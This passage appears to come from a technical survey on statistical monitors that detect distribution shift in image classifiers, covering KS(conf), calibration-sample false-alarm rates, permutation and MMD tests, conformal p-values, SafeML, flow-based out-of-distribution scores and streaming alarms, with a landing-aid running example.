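| Bins alternately hold 15 and 5 values | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.7 | 25 (alarm) |
| Threshold | 0.134 | 0.461 | 2.49 | 16.9 |

Anderson–Darling is best for detecting changes in the tails, such as a few images with extremely low confidence. Both Anderson–Darling and Cramér–von Mises do well when many scores shift slightly in the same direction. KS is strongest when the gap between the observed and uniform cumulative curves is largest near the middle of the distribution. Chi-square can detect clusters that cancel out in the cumulative curve, but it ignores the order of the bins, which makes it less sensitive when the whole distribution shifts in one direction.

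The first row is probably the most important for a safety monitor, because a small share of very unusual inputs can break a strict certificate and the KS test is poor at detecting them. Engineers have to pick the statistic before they see the batch, because running all four and reporting the most extreme result would raise the false-alarm rate.

### Ties and discrete scores

The transform needs a continuous score, but real scores often have ties. For example, a confident network's score may round to exactly 1.0 for 30% of reference images. *F* maps all of these to 1, so the batch's staircase reaches only about 0.7 just before its final jump, where a uniform distribution would be close to 1. This gap of about 0.3 raises an alarm on nearly every batch of 100, even when the context matches perfectly.

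The monitor can fix this by spreading tied values at random over the gap they leave. If a score *s* has probability *p* under the reference distribution, the monitor replaces it with a random point between *F(s)* − *p* and *F(s)*, and the result is exactly uniform. Sun and Lampert similarly add a little random noise to the calibration confidences. New confidences need the same noise, or a new score of exactly 1.0 would rank above all the perturbed ones. Because of the randomness, two runs on the same batch can give slightly different answers.

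If a score has only a few possible values, as when it is the predicted class, a chi-square test on the classes themselves is more natural. A common rule of thumb is that the test needs at least five expected inputs per class, which means a batch of at least 5,000 for a classifier with 1,000 equally common classes.

### KS(conf)

Sun and Lampert combined these parts in KS(conf), short for "Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of confidences", a monitor for image classifiers. It requires no access to the network's internals and no examples of the shift.

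The system calibrates at installation, while a human expert confirms that conditions are normal. It runs the classifier on *n* images and sorts their confidences, Z₁ to Z_n. It then sets F(Z_k) = k/(n+1), with F(0) = 0 and F(1) = 1, and draws straight lines between these points. Sun and Lampert call this function the inverse cumulative distribution function in the 2018 text, but it turns scores into probabilities, so it is the cumulative distribution function itself, as they write in the later journal version.

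In operation, the system passes each batch of *m* confidences through *F*, computes D and compares it with the tabulated threshold. This takes far less computation than running the network. An operator can change the false-alarm rate by looking up another threshold, without new calibration data.

The 2018 version adds a filtering step to help the operator find the cause of an alarm. To pick *w* suspicious images, the system divides the interval from 0 to 1 into *m/w* (rounded up) equal bins, finds the fullest one, and draws *w* images from it at random. Under the reference distribution each bin would hold about *w* images, so a much fuller bin probably contains unexpected images.

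#### Networks and data

Sun and Lampert tested five networks. MobileNet25 and SqueezeNet are small enough for phones, ResNet50 and VGG19 are standard networks, and NASNetAlarge is large and more accurate. All five were trained on the 1.2 million training images of ImageNet, which cover 1,000 classes. Sun and Lampert used the 50,000 validation images for calibration and the 100,000 test images as normal input.

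For shifted input, they used 7,913 photographs from the Animals with Attributes 2 dataset, showing ten kinds of animal that are not among the 1,000 classes, and 3,456 video frames from the DAVIS dataset. They also simulated a frozen camera by filling whole batches with copies of one image.

#### False alarms

The experiments used 10,000 batches of normal images for each setting, with batch sizes of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and target false-alarm rates from 0.01% to 50%. KS(conf)'s false-alarm rate stayed close to the target in every setting. A test of the batch's average confidence did as well when its threshold came from thousands of simulated batches, but it raised too many false alarms on small batches when the threshold assumed a bell curve for the average. A chi-square test on the predicted classes raised far too many at every batch size, because even 1,000 images give only about one per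 class.

#### Detection

At a false-alarm rate of 1% and a batch size of 1,000, KS(conf) detected every one of these shifts in every network. The test for low average confidence missed four of the ten animals (blue whale, bobcat, seal and sheep) all or nearly all of the time. The networks' confidence was higher on bobcats than on ordinary ImageNet pictures, so a test for low confidence alone can't detect them. A two-sided version of the test detected the bobcats but still missed many batches of blue whales and sheep.

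Smaller batches were often enough. Reliable detection took 50 to 100 images for the video frames, 50 to 1,000 for the individual animals, and 1,000 to 5,000 for a mixture of all ten animals. With 10 images from that mixture, no test had both a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate.

KS(conf) detected a frozen camera from as few as 30 copies of an image, even when the image was an ordinary ImageNet picture. When all the scores are identical, their empirical distribution jumps from 0 to 1 at a single score, so D is at least 0.5 wherever that score falls, which exceeds the 1% threshold of 0.29 for 30 images.

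Sun and Lampert also altered the ImageNet test images to imitate camera faults. The table shows the smallest batch size they tried at which KS(conf) detected the fault in every one of 10,000 batches, at a 1% false-alarm rate. A dash means that a batch size of 10,000 images was not enough.

| Fault | MobileNet25 | SqueezeNet | ResNet50 | VGG19 | NASNetAlarge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild blur | 100 | 30 | 50 | 30 | 300 |
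| Moderate sensor noise | 300 | 300 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1% dead pixels | 1,000 | 300 | 300 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Half the brightness | 10,000 | 500 | 3,000 | 1,000 | – |
| Red and blue swapped | 1,000 | 500 | 300 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Flipped top to bottom | 300 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Flipped left to right | – | – | – | – | – |

The best classifier, NASNetAlarge, was the hardest to monitor. Its confidence barely changes under moderate faults, even though its answers may be wrong. Worse damage can also be harder to detect. With 60% of pixels dead, detection required batches of 30 images, but with 80% dead it required 1,000, because the classifier's confidence had climbed back to normal levels. When every pixel was randomly black or white, NASNetAlarge labelled all the images "window screen" with high confidence.

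The filtering step always did better than picking images at random. An obvious alternative, picking the ten images with the lowest confidence, sometimes worked very well, as with bats, but did worse than random for blue whales and bobcats.

Sun and Lampert name several weaknesses of the test. It assumes independent images, so it needs a different calibration for video. An adversary who can adjust every image can keep the confidences looking normal. With a very large batch, the test raises an alarm over trivial differences, including random quirks of the calibration sample.

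### Why a finite calibration sample causes extra false alarms

That last problem also arises with small batches if the calibration sample is small. In *Why Empirical p-Values Are Not Uniform*, Lis (2026) analysed it for banks, which use the same transform to check their risk models. The monitor estimates *F* from *n* calibration scores, whereas the theory assumes that *F* is known. Every input in the batch is transformed with the same estimate, so the transformed values share its random error. They are therefore not independent uniform draws, even when the context matches.

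Lis splits the gap between the batch's empirical distribution function and the diagonal expected under uniformity into the random scatter of the *m* batch values, about 1/√m, and the error in estimating *F* from *n* calibration values, about 1/√n. Their variances add, so the total gap scales as √(1/m + 1/n). The gap in a two-sample test scales the same way, and Lis shows that the two KS statistics differ negligibly when both samples are large. Simulations with 252 calibration values confirmed this. Anderson–Darling and Cramér–von Mises tests have the same problem.

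The two-sample limit gives the actual false-alarm rate. For large samples from the same distribution, the probability that D exceeds ε is about 2exp(−2ε²mn/(m+n)). Substituting the one-sample threshold, with ε² = ln(2/α)/(2m), gives

actual false-alarm rate ≈ 2(α/2)^(n/(m+n)).

With a nominal rate of 5% and a calibration sample as large as the batch, the formula gives a false-alarm rate of 2√0.025, or 32%. The exact limit includes smaller terms that lower it to 31%. The rate is about 17% when n = 2m, 7% when n = 10m and 5.2% when n = 100m. KS(conf) met its target rates because it used 50,000 calibration images for batches of up to 1,000. For the largest batches in its detection experiments, which had 10,000 images, the same formula gives a rate of about 2.4% when the nominal rate is 1%.

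These rates are averages over possible calibration samples. A deployed monitor has only one sample, and if it is unusual, every batch will have a higher chance of a false alarm.

The simplest remedy is to use the two-sample threshold, √(½ ln(2/α)(1/m + 1/n)). For a batch of 100 at the 5% level, the threshold is 0.142 with 1,000 calibration scores and 0.192 with 100, compared with 0.136 when *F* is known exactly. A small calibration sample therefore reduces the test's power, because the monitor alarms only at a larger gap.

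Lis found that the extra variation disappears if each new input has its own independent calibration sample, but few operators could collect that much data. A rolling window, which compares each input with the *n* before it, causes another problem. Each input later becomes part of the reference for others, so the transformed values depend on each other. When the batch was about as large as the window, the resulting p-values had almost no relation to the correct ones.

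#### Permutation thresholds

A *permutation test* avoids large-sample formulas. The monitor pools the calibration scores and the batch, shuffles them, splits them into two groups of the original sizes, and recomputes the statistic. It does this B times. *MMD Two-sample Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Missing Data* (2024) defines the threshold as the value whose rank from the top is α(B+1), rounded up, among the original statistic and the B shuffled ones. With 999 shuffles and a false-alarm rate α of 5%, the monitor alarms if the original statistic exceeds the 50th largest of the 1,000 values.

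This works because the pooled data are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, so the original split is like any other random split and its statistic is equally likely to have any rank. *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) points out that the false-alarm rate is at most α for any sample size and any statistic. Ties do not break this bound, since they occur in the shuffled data too. Shuffling does not remove the dependence between successive batches that share one calibration sample, and repeated testing needs its own correction.

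### SafeML

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of current practice, distinguishes hypothesis tests from distance measurement, which measures how far apart two distributions are. *SafeML* (Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues, 2020) began as a distance-measurement method. It stores the cumulative distribution of each input feature for each class in the training data. In operation, the system collects inputs in a buffer, groups them by predicted class, and compares their distributions with the stored ones. If the distance is small, the system accepts the classifier's output. Otherwise it switches to a fallback or calls a human, for instance by asking the driver to take over.

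The distances include KS and Anderson–Darling. The *Kuiper* distance adds the largest gap above the reference curve to the largest gap below it, so it responds well to changes in spread. The *Wasserstein* distance is the area between the two curves, or equivalently the average distance scores must move to turn one distribution into the other. A fifth measure combines Wasserstein and Anderson–Darling.

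Aslansefat and colleagues also tried to predict accuracy from the distance, using three artificial datasets and five kinds of classifier. On one dataset, four classifiers had a worst-case accuracy of 97% to nearly 100%, and the KS distance gave a cautious estimate of about 93%. The estimates were most optimistic for the worst classifier, a linear one poorly suited to the problem. It was right only 59% of the time on average, but KS implied 77%, Anderson–Darling 90% and the combined measure 99%. The estimates carry no guarantee, because the argument behind them applies reasoning about the error in separating two classes to the difference between training data and field data.

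The first paper also left open how many inputs to buffer and what distance should count as too large. In *Keep your Distance*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to choose both. They calculated the sample size needed to distinguish training data from test data with adequate power. In a driving simulator, this was 91 inputs, which they raised to about 120 with a safety factor of 1.3, or four seconds of driving at 30 frames a second. They started with a threshold equal to the distance between the training data and the inputs that the classifier got wrong, then raised the threshold in small steps to reduce false alarms.

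Misclassified inputs were farther away. For one classifier, their average KS distance was 0.083, compared with 0.019 for correctly classified inputs. With moderate drivers, the procedure found a workable threshold for every distance except KS. With dangerous drivers, the balance between correct and false alarms was much worse. The researchers made the task easier by comparing batches that were at least 80% correct with batches that were entirely wrong. In a separate test on traffic signs, using features from the network's last layer, the distances completely separated correct from incorrect classifications. However, most of the errors came from a class of sign that the researchers had deliberately left out of training.

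The sample size is probably too small for real driving, because frames from the same four seconds are nearly identical. A threshold chosen from classification errors also does not determine the false-alarm rate for detecting a change of context.

Later versions of SafeML add a p-value. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) uses SafeML in a simulated convoy of self-driving vehicles that read traffic signs. The method computes a Wasserstein distance for each of the three colour channels, estimates its p-value by resampling, and declares the reading unreliable if any of the three p-values is 0.01 or less. Without a Bonferroni correction, the false-alarm rate can be as high as 3%, even if each p-value is valid.

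DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification on uncertainty in machine learning, cites SafeML. But *Q-SafeML* (2025) reports that tuning the threshold remains a challenge, and SafeML's documentation gives no universally safe buffer size or confidence threshold. A threshold from a two-sample or permutation test would at least hold the false-alarm rate at a chosen level for any of SafeML's distances, provided the inputs are exchangeable.

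### Testing several scores at once

Separate tests on several scores, even with a Bonferroni correction, can miss a change in how the scores depend on each other. Suppose half of the reference images are bright and sharp, and the other half are dark and blurry. If half of the new batch is bright and blurry and the other half is dark and sharp, the distributions of brightness and sharpness are both unchanged, and only a joint test can detect the difference.

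The KS distance extends to several dimensions, but it becomes slow to compute. Jacobs and Phillips give fast algorithms for up to four scores and show that comparable speed is unlikely for more than four. The usual alternative is the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) defines it by averaging each function in a chosen family of smooth functions under both distributions and taking the largest difference between the two averages.

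In practice this reduces to comparing pairs of inputs. A *kernel* k(x, y) measures the similarity of two inputs. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x−y‖²/(2σ²)), which is 1 for identical inputs and falls toward 0 as they move apart. If x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ from Q, then

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

The first two terms are the average similarity within each distribution, and the last is twice the average similarity between them. With a Gaussian kernel, the result is zero only if P and Q are equal. Other kernels can miss differences. A quadratic kernel, for example, cannot distinguish two distributions with the same mean and variance.

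To estimate MMD², the monitor averages the kernel over pairs of different inputs within each group, adds the two averages, and subtracts twice the average across groups. Suppose there are three calibration images and three new images, with similarity 0.9 within each group and 0.1 across groups. The estimate is 0.9 + 0.9 − 2 × 0.1 = 1.6. There are 20 ways to split six images into two groups of three. The original split and the same split with the groups swapped give 1.6, and the other 18 give about −0.18 (the estimate can be negative even though the true value cannot). The permutation p-value is 2/20, or 10%, so a test with three images per group can never trigger an alarm at the 5% level, however strange the new images are. With four images per group there are 70 splits, and the smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or 2.9%.

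The width σ of the kernel determines what the test can detect. A very small σ makes all inputs look equally different, and a very large one makes them all look alike. Engineers often set σ to the median distance between the pooled inputs. Shuffling doesn't change that median, so choosing σ this way adds no false alarms. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) warns that values of MMD² from different kernels are not comparable, and instead compares kernels by the power of their permutation tests. Jacobs and Phillips note that measuring a score in different units changes the MMD and the Wasserstein distance but not the KS distance.

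The MMD test's computing time grows with the square of the number of inputs, and the shuffles add to it. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes systems that compute KS and MMD statistics separately from the prediction service to avoid slowing it down. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) presents a variant of the MMD test that needs no shuffling and runs hundreds of times faster, but loses power by a factor of about √2.

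A joint test isn't always more powerful than separate tests on each score. In *Failing Loudly*, the best kernel (MMD) test detected fewer shifts in batches of 1,000 images than separate KS tests on softmax outputs did. An MMD test checks for every kind of difference at once, and most of the shifts in that study were detectable in individual scores.

Permutation thresholds also fail if the inputs are not exchangeable. If the landing aid's batches contain successive images from one approach, shuffling single images produces batches that are more varied than real ones, and a normal batch could trigger an alarm. Engineers can shuffle whole approaches instead. Five approaches on each side give 252 splits, which is enough to test at a false-alarm rate of 1% but not at 0.1%.

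## Testing a single input

The permutation test also works when the batch is a single input. With *n* calibration images and one new image, there are only *n* + 1 ways to choose which pooled image counts as new. The monitor can therefore try every choice instead of shuffling at random, and the resulting p-value is the conformal p-value.

### The conformal p-value

Suppose that larger scores are more unusual, as with reconstruction error. The conformal p-value of a new input is then

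p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as the new score) / (n + 1).

If 11 of 999 calibration images have a reconstruction error at least as large as the new image's, the p-value is (11 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.012. The monitor raises an alarm if its false-alarm rate is set to 5%, but not if it is set to 1%.

The proof that this is a valid p-value needs only exchangeability, which means that reordering the n + 1 scores does not change their joint distribution under the null hypothesis. If no two scores are equal, the new score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 (the largest) to n + 1, and p is that rank divided by n + 1. So p is at most *a* when the rank is at most a(n + 1). The number of such ranks is a(n + 1) rounded down, and each has probability 1/(n + 1), so the probability that p is at most *a* is itself at most *a*. If some scores are equal, breaking the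 ties at random makes every rank equally likely again. The formula treats scores tied with the new one as larger, so its p-value is at least as large as the one from random tie-breaking, and the bound still holds.

Like other permutation tests, this one is valid for any sample size and any score that engineers fix without using the calibration sample.

With n calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which occurs when the new score is larger than every calibration score. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore needs at least 9,999 calibration inputs, because with fewer, no input could trigger an alarm.

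Near-duplicate images raise the smallest p-value a test can give. The landing aid's 1,458 validation images would allow p-values as low as 0.07% if the next image were exchangeable with all of them, but they show only five runways. If the next landing is at a new runway, its image is exchangeable with only one image from each of the five, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/6.

### The false-alarm rate for one calibration sample

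The proof treats both the new input and the calibration sample as random, so the false-alarm rate it guarantees is again an average over possible calibration samples. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022) call this averaged guarantee *marginal* and a guarantee for the particular calibration sample in use *calibration-conditional*.

The distribution of the realised false-alarm rate follows from the probability integral transform, which replaces each score with the probability that a reference input scores at least as high. Small transformed values therefore indicate unusual inputs. If the score is continuous, the *n* transformed calibration values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The monitor alarms when the new input's transformed value is below U_ℓ, the ℓ-th smallest calibration value, where ℓ is α(n + 1) rounded down and α is the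 chosen false-alarm rate. A new reference input's transformed value falls below U_ℓ with probability U_ℓ, so the realised false-alarm rate is U_ℓ.

For U_ℓ to be close to some number *u*, ℓ − 1 of the calibration values must lie below *u*, one must lie close to it, and the other n − ℓ must lie above it. The density of U_ℓ is therefore proportional to u^(ℓ−1)(1−u)^(n−ℓ). This is the *beta distribution* with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, which has

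mean = ℓ/(n + 1), variance = ℓ(n + 1 − ℓ) / [(n + 1)²(n + 2)].

With n = 1,000 and α = 0.05, ℓ is 50. Across calibration samples, the false-alarm rate has a mean of 4.995% and a standard deviation of √(50 × 951/(1,001² × 1,002)), or about 0.7 percentage points. The rate is above 6% for roughly 8% of calibration samples.

The relative error is about 1/√(nα), so it is larger for stricter monitors. With 1,000 calibration inputs, it is 14% at α = 5% and 31% at α = 1%. At α = 1 in 10,000, with the minimum of 9,999 calibration inputs, the standard deviation is as large as the target, and about one calibration sample in seven gives more than twice the intended false-alarm rate. Reducing the relative error to 10% at this α would take about a million calibration inputs.

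### Correcting for an unlucky sample

Bates and colleagues correct the p-values so that, with high probability, they are valid for the calibration sample actually held. They choose a small δ and bounds b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ b_n such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every ordered calibration value U_i is at most b_i. The monitor then replaces a p-value of i/(n + 1) with b_i. A reference input gets a corrected value of b_i or less with probability U_i, which is at most b_i whenever the bounds hold. The bounds hold for all *i* at once, so the operator can choose the alarm threshold later.

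The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality behind the KS threshold gives bounds that add the same amount, √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), to every p-value. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, this raises the smallest p-value from 0.001 to about 0.04, so a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate could never raise an alarm. Bates and colleagues instead use a generalised form of Simes' inequality, which is much tighter for small p-values. It raises the smallest p-value to 0.0046 and a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038.

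The correction still reduces power. In this example, a monitor with a 5% threshold on the corrected p-value alarms only when the original p-value is at most 3.3%. For a 1% threshold, the original p-value must be at most 0.4%. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 requires about 46,000 calibration inputs, because the smallest corrected value is about 4.6/n.

More calibration data doesn't entirely remove this drawback. Even with an unlimited sample, the Simes correction keeps the effective false-alarm rate of a single test at three quarters of the target or lower. Bates and colleagues therefore developed another version that uses simulation to combine the Simes bounds with bounds that are tighter for moderate p-values. Its effective rate approaches the target as the sample grows, and the simulation takes a few seconds for up to 10,000 calibration inputs.

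### Testing many inputs against one sample

P-values computed from the same calibration sample of size *n* share its random error. The correlation between any two is only 1/(*n* + 2), but these correlations add up over the many pairs in a batch. The variance of the sum of *m* p-values is about 1 + *m*/*n* times what it would be if they were independent.

This is enough to invalidate *Fisher's method*, a standard way to combine the p-values of a batch into one test. The method adds up −2 ln p over the m inputs in the batch and compares the total with a chi-square distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. Bates and colleagues showed that when the batch is three times as large as the calibration sample, a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% becomes 20.5% on average, and 72% or more for one calibration sample in ten. Their correction for large samples divides the difference between the total and its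 expected value, 2m, by √(1 + m/n), where n is the size of the calibration sample.

An engineer reviewing a day's images may want to know which ones are unusual, not whether the batch has shifted. Suppose 20 of 1,000 images are from outside the reference distribution. A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate raises about 10 false alarms on the other 980, so even if it catches all 20, about a third of its alarms are false. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of alarms that are false, where the share counts as zero if there are no alarms.

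The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* controls this rate. It sorts the *m* p-values in ascending order, finds the largest *k* for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the inputs with the *k* smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues proved that this keeps the false discovery rate at or below α for conformal p-values, because the shared calibration sample pushes all the p-values in the same direction and the procedure remains valid under that kind of dependence. The guarantee is again an average over calibration samples. With the corrected p-values, it holds for the particular sample in use with probability at least 1 − δ.

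The number of calibration inputs limits this procedure too. With 1,000 test images and a target false discovery rate of 10%, a lone unusual image must have a p-value of at most 0.0001 to be flagged, which requires at least 9,999 calibration images. If 20 images score higher than the whole calibration sample, their p-values need only be 0.002 or less, so 499 calibration images are enough.

### Combining several scores for one input

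A monitor can also compute several scores for one input, since no single score detects every kind of shift. Adding the scores can hide a shift. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two independent scores that each have mean 0 and variance 1 under the null hypothesis. If the new context raises one mean to 1 and lowers the other to −1, the sum has the same distribution as before. A test of the sum then raises an alarm no more often than its false-alarm rate, while separate tests can detect the change.

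Their method computes a conformal p-value for each of K scores and sorts them. It raises an alarm if, for any *i*, the i-th smallest p-value is at most

αi / [K(1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)].

The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K allows for any dependence between the scores. This is needed because scores of the same image can be strongly related, and the result of Bates and colleagues doesn't cover that case. The factor 1 + ε allows for an unlucky calibration sample. If the sample is large enough, the false-alarm rate is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. For 11 scores, α = 10%, δ = 10% and ε = 1, the condition for this guarantee requires about 10,600 calibration inputs.

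The allowance for dependence reduces the test's power. With 11 scores the sum is about 3, so a single extreme score must meet a threshold about three times as strict as under a Bonferroni correction with the same allowance for the calibration sample. The method is more lenient than Bonferroni only when at least four scores are unusual together.

Magesh and colleagues tested it on two image classifiers, ResNet34 and DenseNet, with CIFAR-10 photographs as the reference. The shifted images came from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and three other collections. They used three kinds of score. *Mahalanobis* scores measure how far a layer's features are from the nearest class average, *Gram* scores measure unusual correlations between features, and the *energy* score summarises the classifier's outputs. The table gives the range of detection rates over the four collections at a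 false-alarm rate of 10%.

| Method | ResNet34 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 83–91% | 83–93% |
| Gram, summed over layers | 92–96% | 80–90% |
| Energy | 73–81% | 42–97% |
| Alarm if at least half of all scores are high | 81–91% | 81–84% |
| Magesh and colleagues' method, all scores | 97–98% | 95–98% |

The combined method's main advantage is consistency. The energy score worked very well for DenseNet on some image collections but detected only 42% of the house numbers. With 5,000 calibration images, the measured false-alarm rates stayed within the target, but those images came from the training set, which is a poor source of calibration data. A false-alarm rate of 10% would also be far too high for a landing aid.

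Reehorst and Schniter (2025), in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, convert p-values to a bell-curve scale and combine them with a likelihood-ratio statistic. They assume that an unusual input lowers the mean of each converted score by at least a fixed amount. This method outperformed Fisher's, Bonferroni's and Simes' methods in their image experiments. Their derivation treats the scores as independent, although they do not expect this to hold in practice. A monitor can avoid relying on independence by ranking the combined statistic against its values for calibration inputs.

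### Why raw likelihood fails

A *generative model* learns the distribution of its training data, so the probability density it assigns to a single input seems a natural score for that input. A *normalizing flow* is a generative model that turns random noise into images through a reversible transformation. Running the transformation backwards turns an image *x* into a noise vector *z*. The log-likelihood of *x* is the log-density of *z* plus a term for how much the transformation stretches or compresses space around *x*.

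*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) found that flows and two other kinds of generative model, trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, gave higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to photographs like those in their training data. A monitor that raises an alarm when likelihood is low would therefore accept the house numbers.

One explanation is the difference between density and probability in high dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the model maps it to a noise vector with 3,072 entries. The density of standard Gaussian noise is highest where every entry is zero, but nearly all draws lie at a distance of about √3,072, or 55, from that point. An image that maps close to zero can therefore have a very high likelihood even though the model would practically never produce it. Other researchers blame errors in the fitted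 model, or point out that likelihood depends mostly on low-level detail. Simple images with plain backgrounds tend to get the highest likelihoods.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) responded with a test for batches. Its single-input version flags an input whose likelihood is far above or below the training average. Researchers are still trying to make likelihood itself more reliable. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) raises the entropy, or randomness, of unusual inputs to do this.

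### Signal in the Noise

Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, discard the likelihood and test the noise vector instead. If the flow is perfect, it maps images from the reference distribution to standard Gaussian noise, so the 3,072 entries of one noise vector should look like independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A single image therefore gives the monitor a batch of numbers, which it can transform with the probability integral transform and then test for uniformity.

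The method, called SITN, uses two statistics. The Anderson–Darling statistic tests whether the noise vector's entries have the right distribution, so it detects an image that maps too close to zero. It ignores the order of the entries, so the second statistic tests for patterns among them. This statistic is the standard deviation of power across the vector's frequencies, divided by the mean power. It is about 1 for pure noise, and repeating patterns such as checkerboards raise it. SITN ranks each statistic against a calibration sample and uses the higher rank as the image's score.

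Bomatter and colleagues trained one flow on each of three image collections and used the other two as shifted data. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces. The table gives the probability that each score rates a shifted image as more unusual than a reference image.

| Reference | Shifted images | Likelihood | Typicality | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 11% | 79% | 95% |
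| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 50% | 42% | 67% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 95% | 99% |
| SVHN | CelebA | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 73% | 69% | 91% |
| CelebA | SVHN | 18% | 66% | 99% |

On CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of artificial damage, SITN averaged 85%, compared with 59% for likelihood and 69% for typicality. Its weakest results were for altered contrast (60%) and fog (64%), and fog is one of the conditions a landing aid most needs to detect. These figures average over all thresholds. Magesh and colleagues point out that a test can have a higher average and still detect less at the low false-alarm rates that matter in practice.

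SITN also has a known weakness with plain backgrounds. The flow fails to turn large uniform patches into proper noise, even in ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, so they remain visible in the noise vector. Calibration keeps the overall false-alarm rate at its target, but images with these patches get a disproportionate share of the false alarms. Landing images with a lot of clear sky might have this problem.

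### How much the guarantee depends on the model

No flow fits its data perfectly. A monitor with thresholds derived for standard Gaussian noise would need a very close fit, because a test on 3,072 values can detect small errors. Suppose the flow maps ordinary images to Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.9 instead of 1. The largest gap between that noise's cumulative distribution function and the standard Gaussian's is about 0.026, while the 5% KS threshold for 3,072 values is 0.025. The monitor would raise an alarm on most ordinary images.

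Flows for simpler data can come close to the theoretical distribution. In *Machine Learning Assisted Parameter-Space Searches for Lensed Gravitational Waves* (2025), 90% of the trained flows passed a KS test on their noise vectors at the 5% level, compared with the 95% expected from perfect flows. According to the paper, few practitioners run this test because it is so hard to pass.

SITN avoids the problem by calibrating on real data. It uses half the calibration sample to rank the two statistics and the other half to set the threshold for the combined score. A poor flow makes the scores of ordinary and unusual images more alike, which reduces power, but it doesn't change the false-alarm rate.

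The bound that Bomatter and colleagues prove is loose, however. With probability at least 1 − δ, the false-alarm rate is at most

α + 4√(ln(4/δ)/n) + √(ln(2/δ)/n).

For the 5,000 images set aside for validation, with δ = 0.1 and α = 5%, this gives 18%. Reducing the extra terms to one percentage point would take almost 900,000 images. The measured rates were close to their targets, which can be explained using a conformal p-value. Once the first half of the sample has been used to fix the score, the monitor can rank a new image's score among those of the other 2,500. The false-alarm rate is then at most 5% on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points across calibration samples.

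In *Making Generative Models Know What They Don't Know via Hypothesis Testing*, Kurscheidt and Vergari also replace likelihood with a goodness-of-fit test on a flow's noise vectors. They also use the test to check the flow itself, by computing p-values for held-out data and testing whether these are uniform, as they should be if the flow fits. For single inputs, they recalibrate the test statistic and report that the resulting p-values are useful for detection when the flow fits well enough.

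The check on the model has to use the p-values from before recalibration. Conformal p-values are uniform for reference inputs even if the flow is useless, so their uniformity is not evidence that the flow fits well. A monitor could therefore have a correct false-alarm rate and almost no power.

### What one input cannot reveal

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, study detectors that learn only from reference data. If the reference and shifted distributions can produce the same inputs, error-free detection is impossible even with a perfect model. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that detection can be unlearnable when the two distributions share no inputs, because any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many pairs of distributions.

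Detection becomes learnable, for example, if a fixed minimum distance separates the two sets of inputs. If the reference inputs also lie within a region of limited size, Garov and Chaudhuri can say in advance how many samples are enough. Haze thickens gradually, so there may be no such gap between clear and foggy images.

The total variation distance TV(P, Q) limits how well any test of a single input can perform. Such a test raises an alarm when the input falls in some set A, so its false-alarm rate is P(A) and its power is Q(A). Its power therefore exceeds its false-alarm rate by at most TV(P, Q).

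The limit can be much tighter at low false-alarm rates. In the airline example, distant images went from a third of the total to 90%, so they became 2.7 times as common and near ones became rarer. If the distribution of images within each group is unchanged, no set of images is more than 2.7 times as likely as before. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate therefore detects the change from one image at most 2.7% of the time, even if its designer knows both distributions exactly. Alarming on every distant image would detect the change 90% of the time, but the false-alarm rate would be 33%.

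## Testing a continuous stream

A monitor on a live stream decides after each input whether to raise an alarm, and it can combine evidence from many inputs when no single input is enough to justify one. The examples below use one image per landing from the landing aid, so the images are roughly independent.

### Why repeating a fixed test fails

Suppose the monitor splits the stream into separate windows and tests each one at a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the windows are independent and the context never changes, the probability of at least one false alarm in 100 windows is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%.

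A stricter test only delays false alarms. If each window has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one passes 50% after 693 independent windows. When windows overlap, false alarms tend to cluster, but a long enough stream still produces them.

### What a designer can control

For a stream, "false-alarm rate" can mean several things. A designer can limit the probability that the monitor ever raises a false alarm, however long it runs. This suits an alarm that grounds a fleet. A weaker option limits that probability over a fixed horizon, such as the next 10,000 landings. The designer can also set the *average run length*, the mean number of inputs before the first false alarm. The 5% test above has an average run length of 20 windows.

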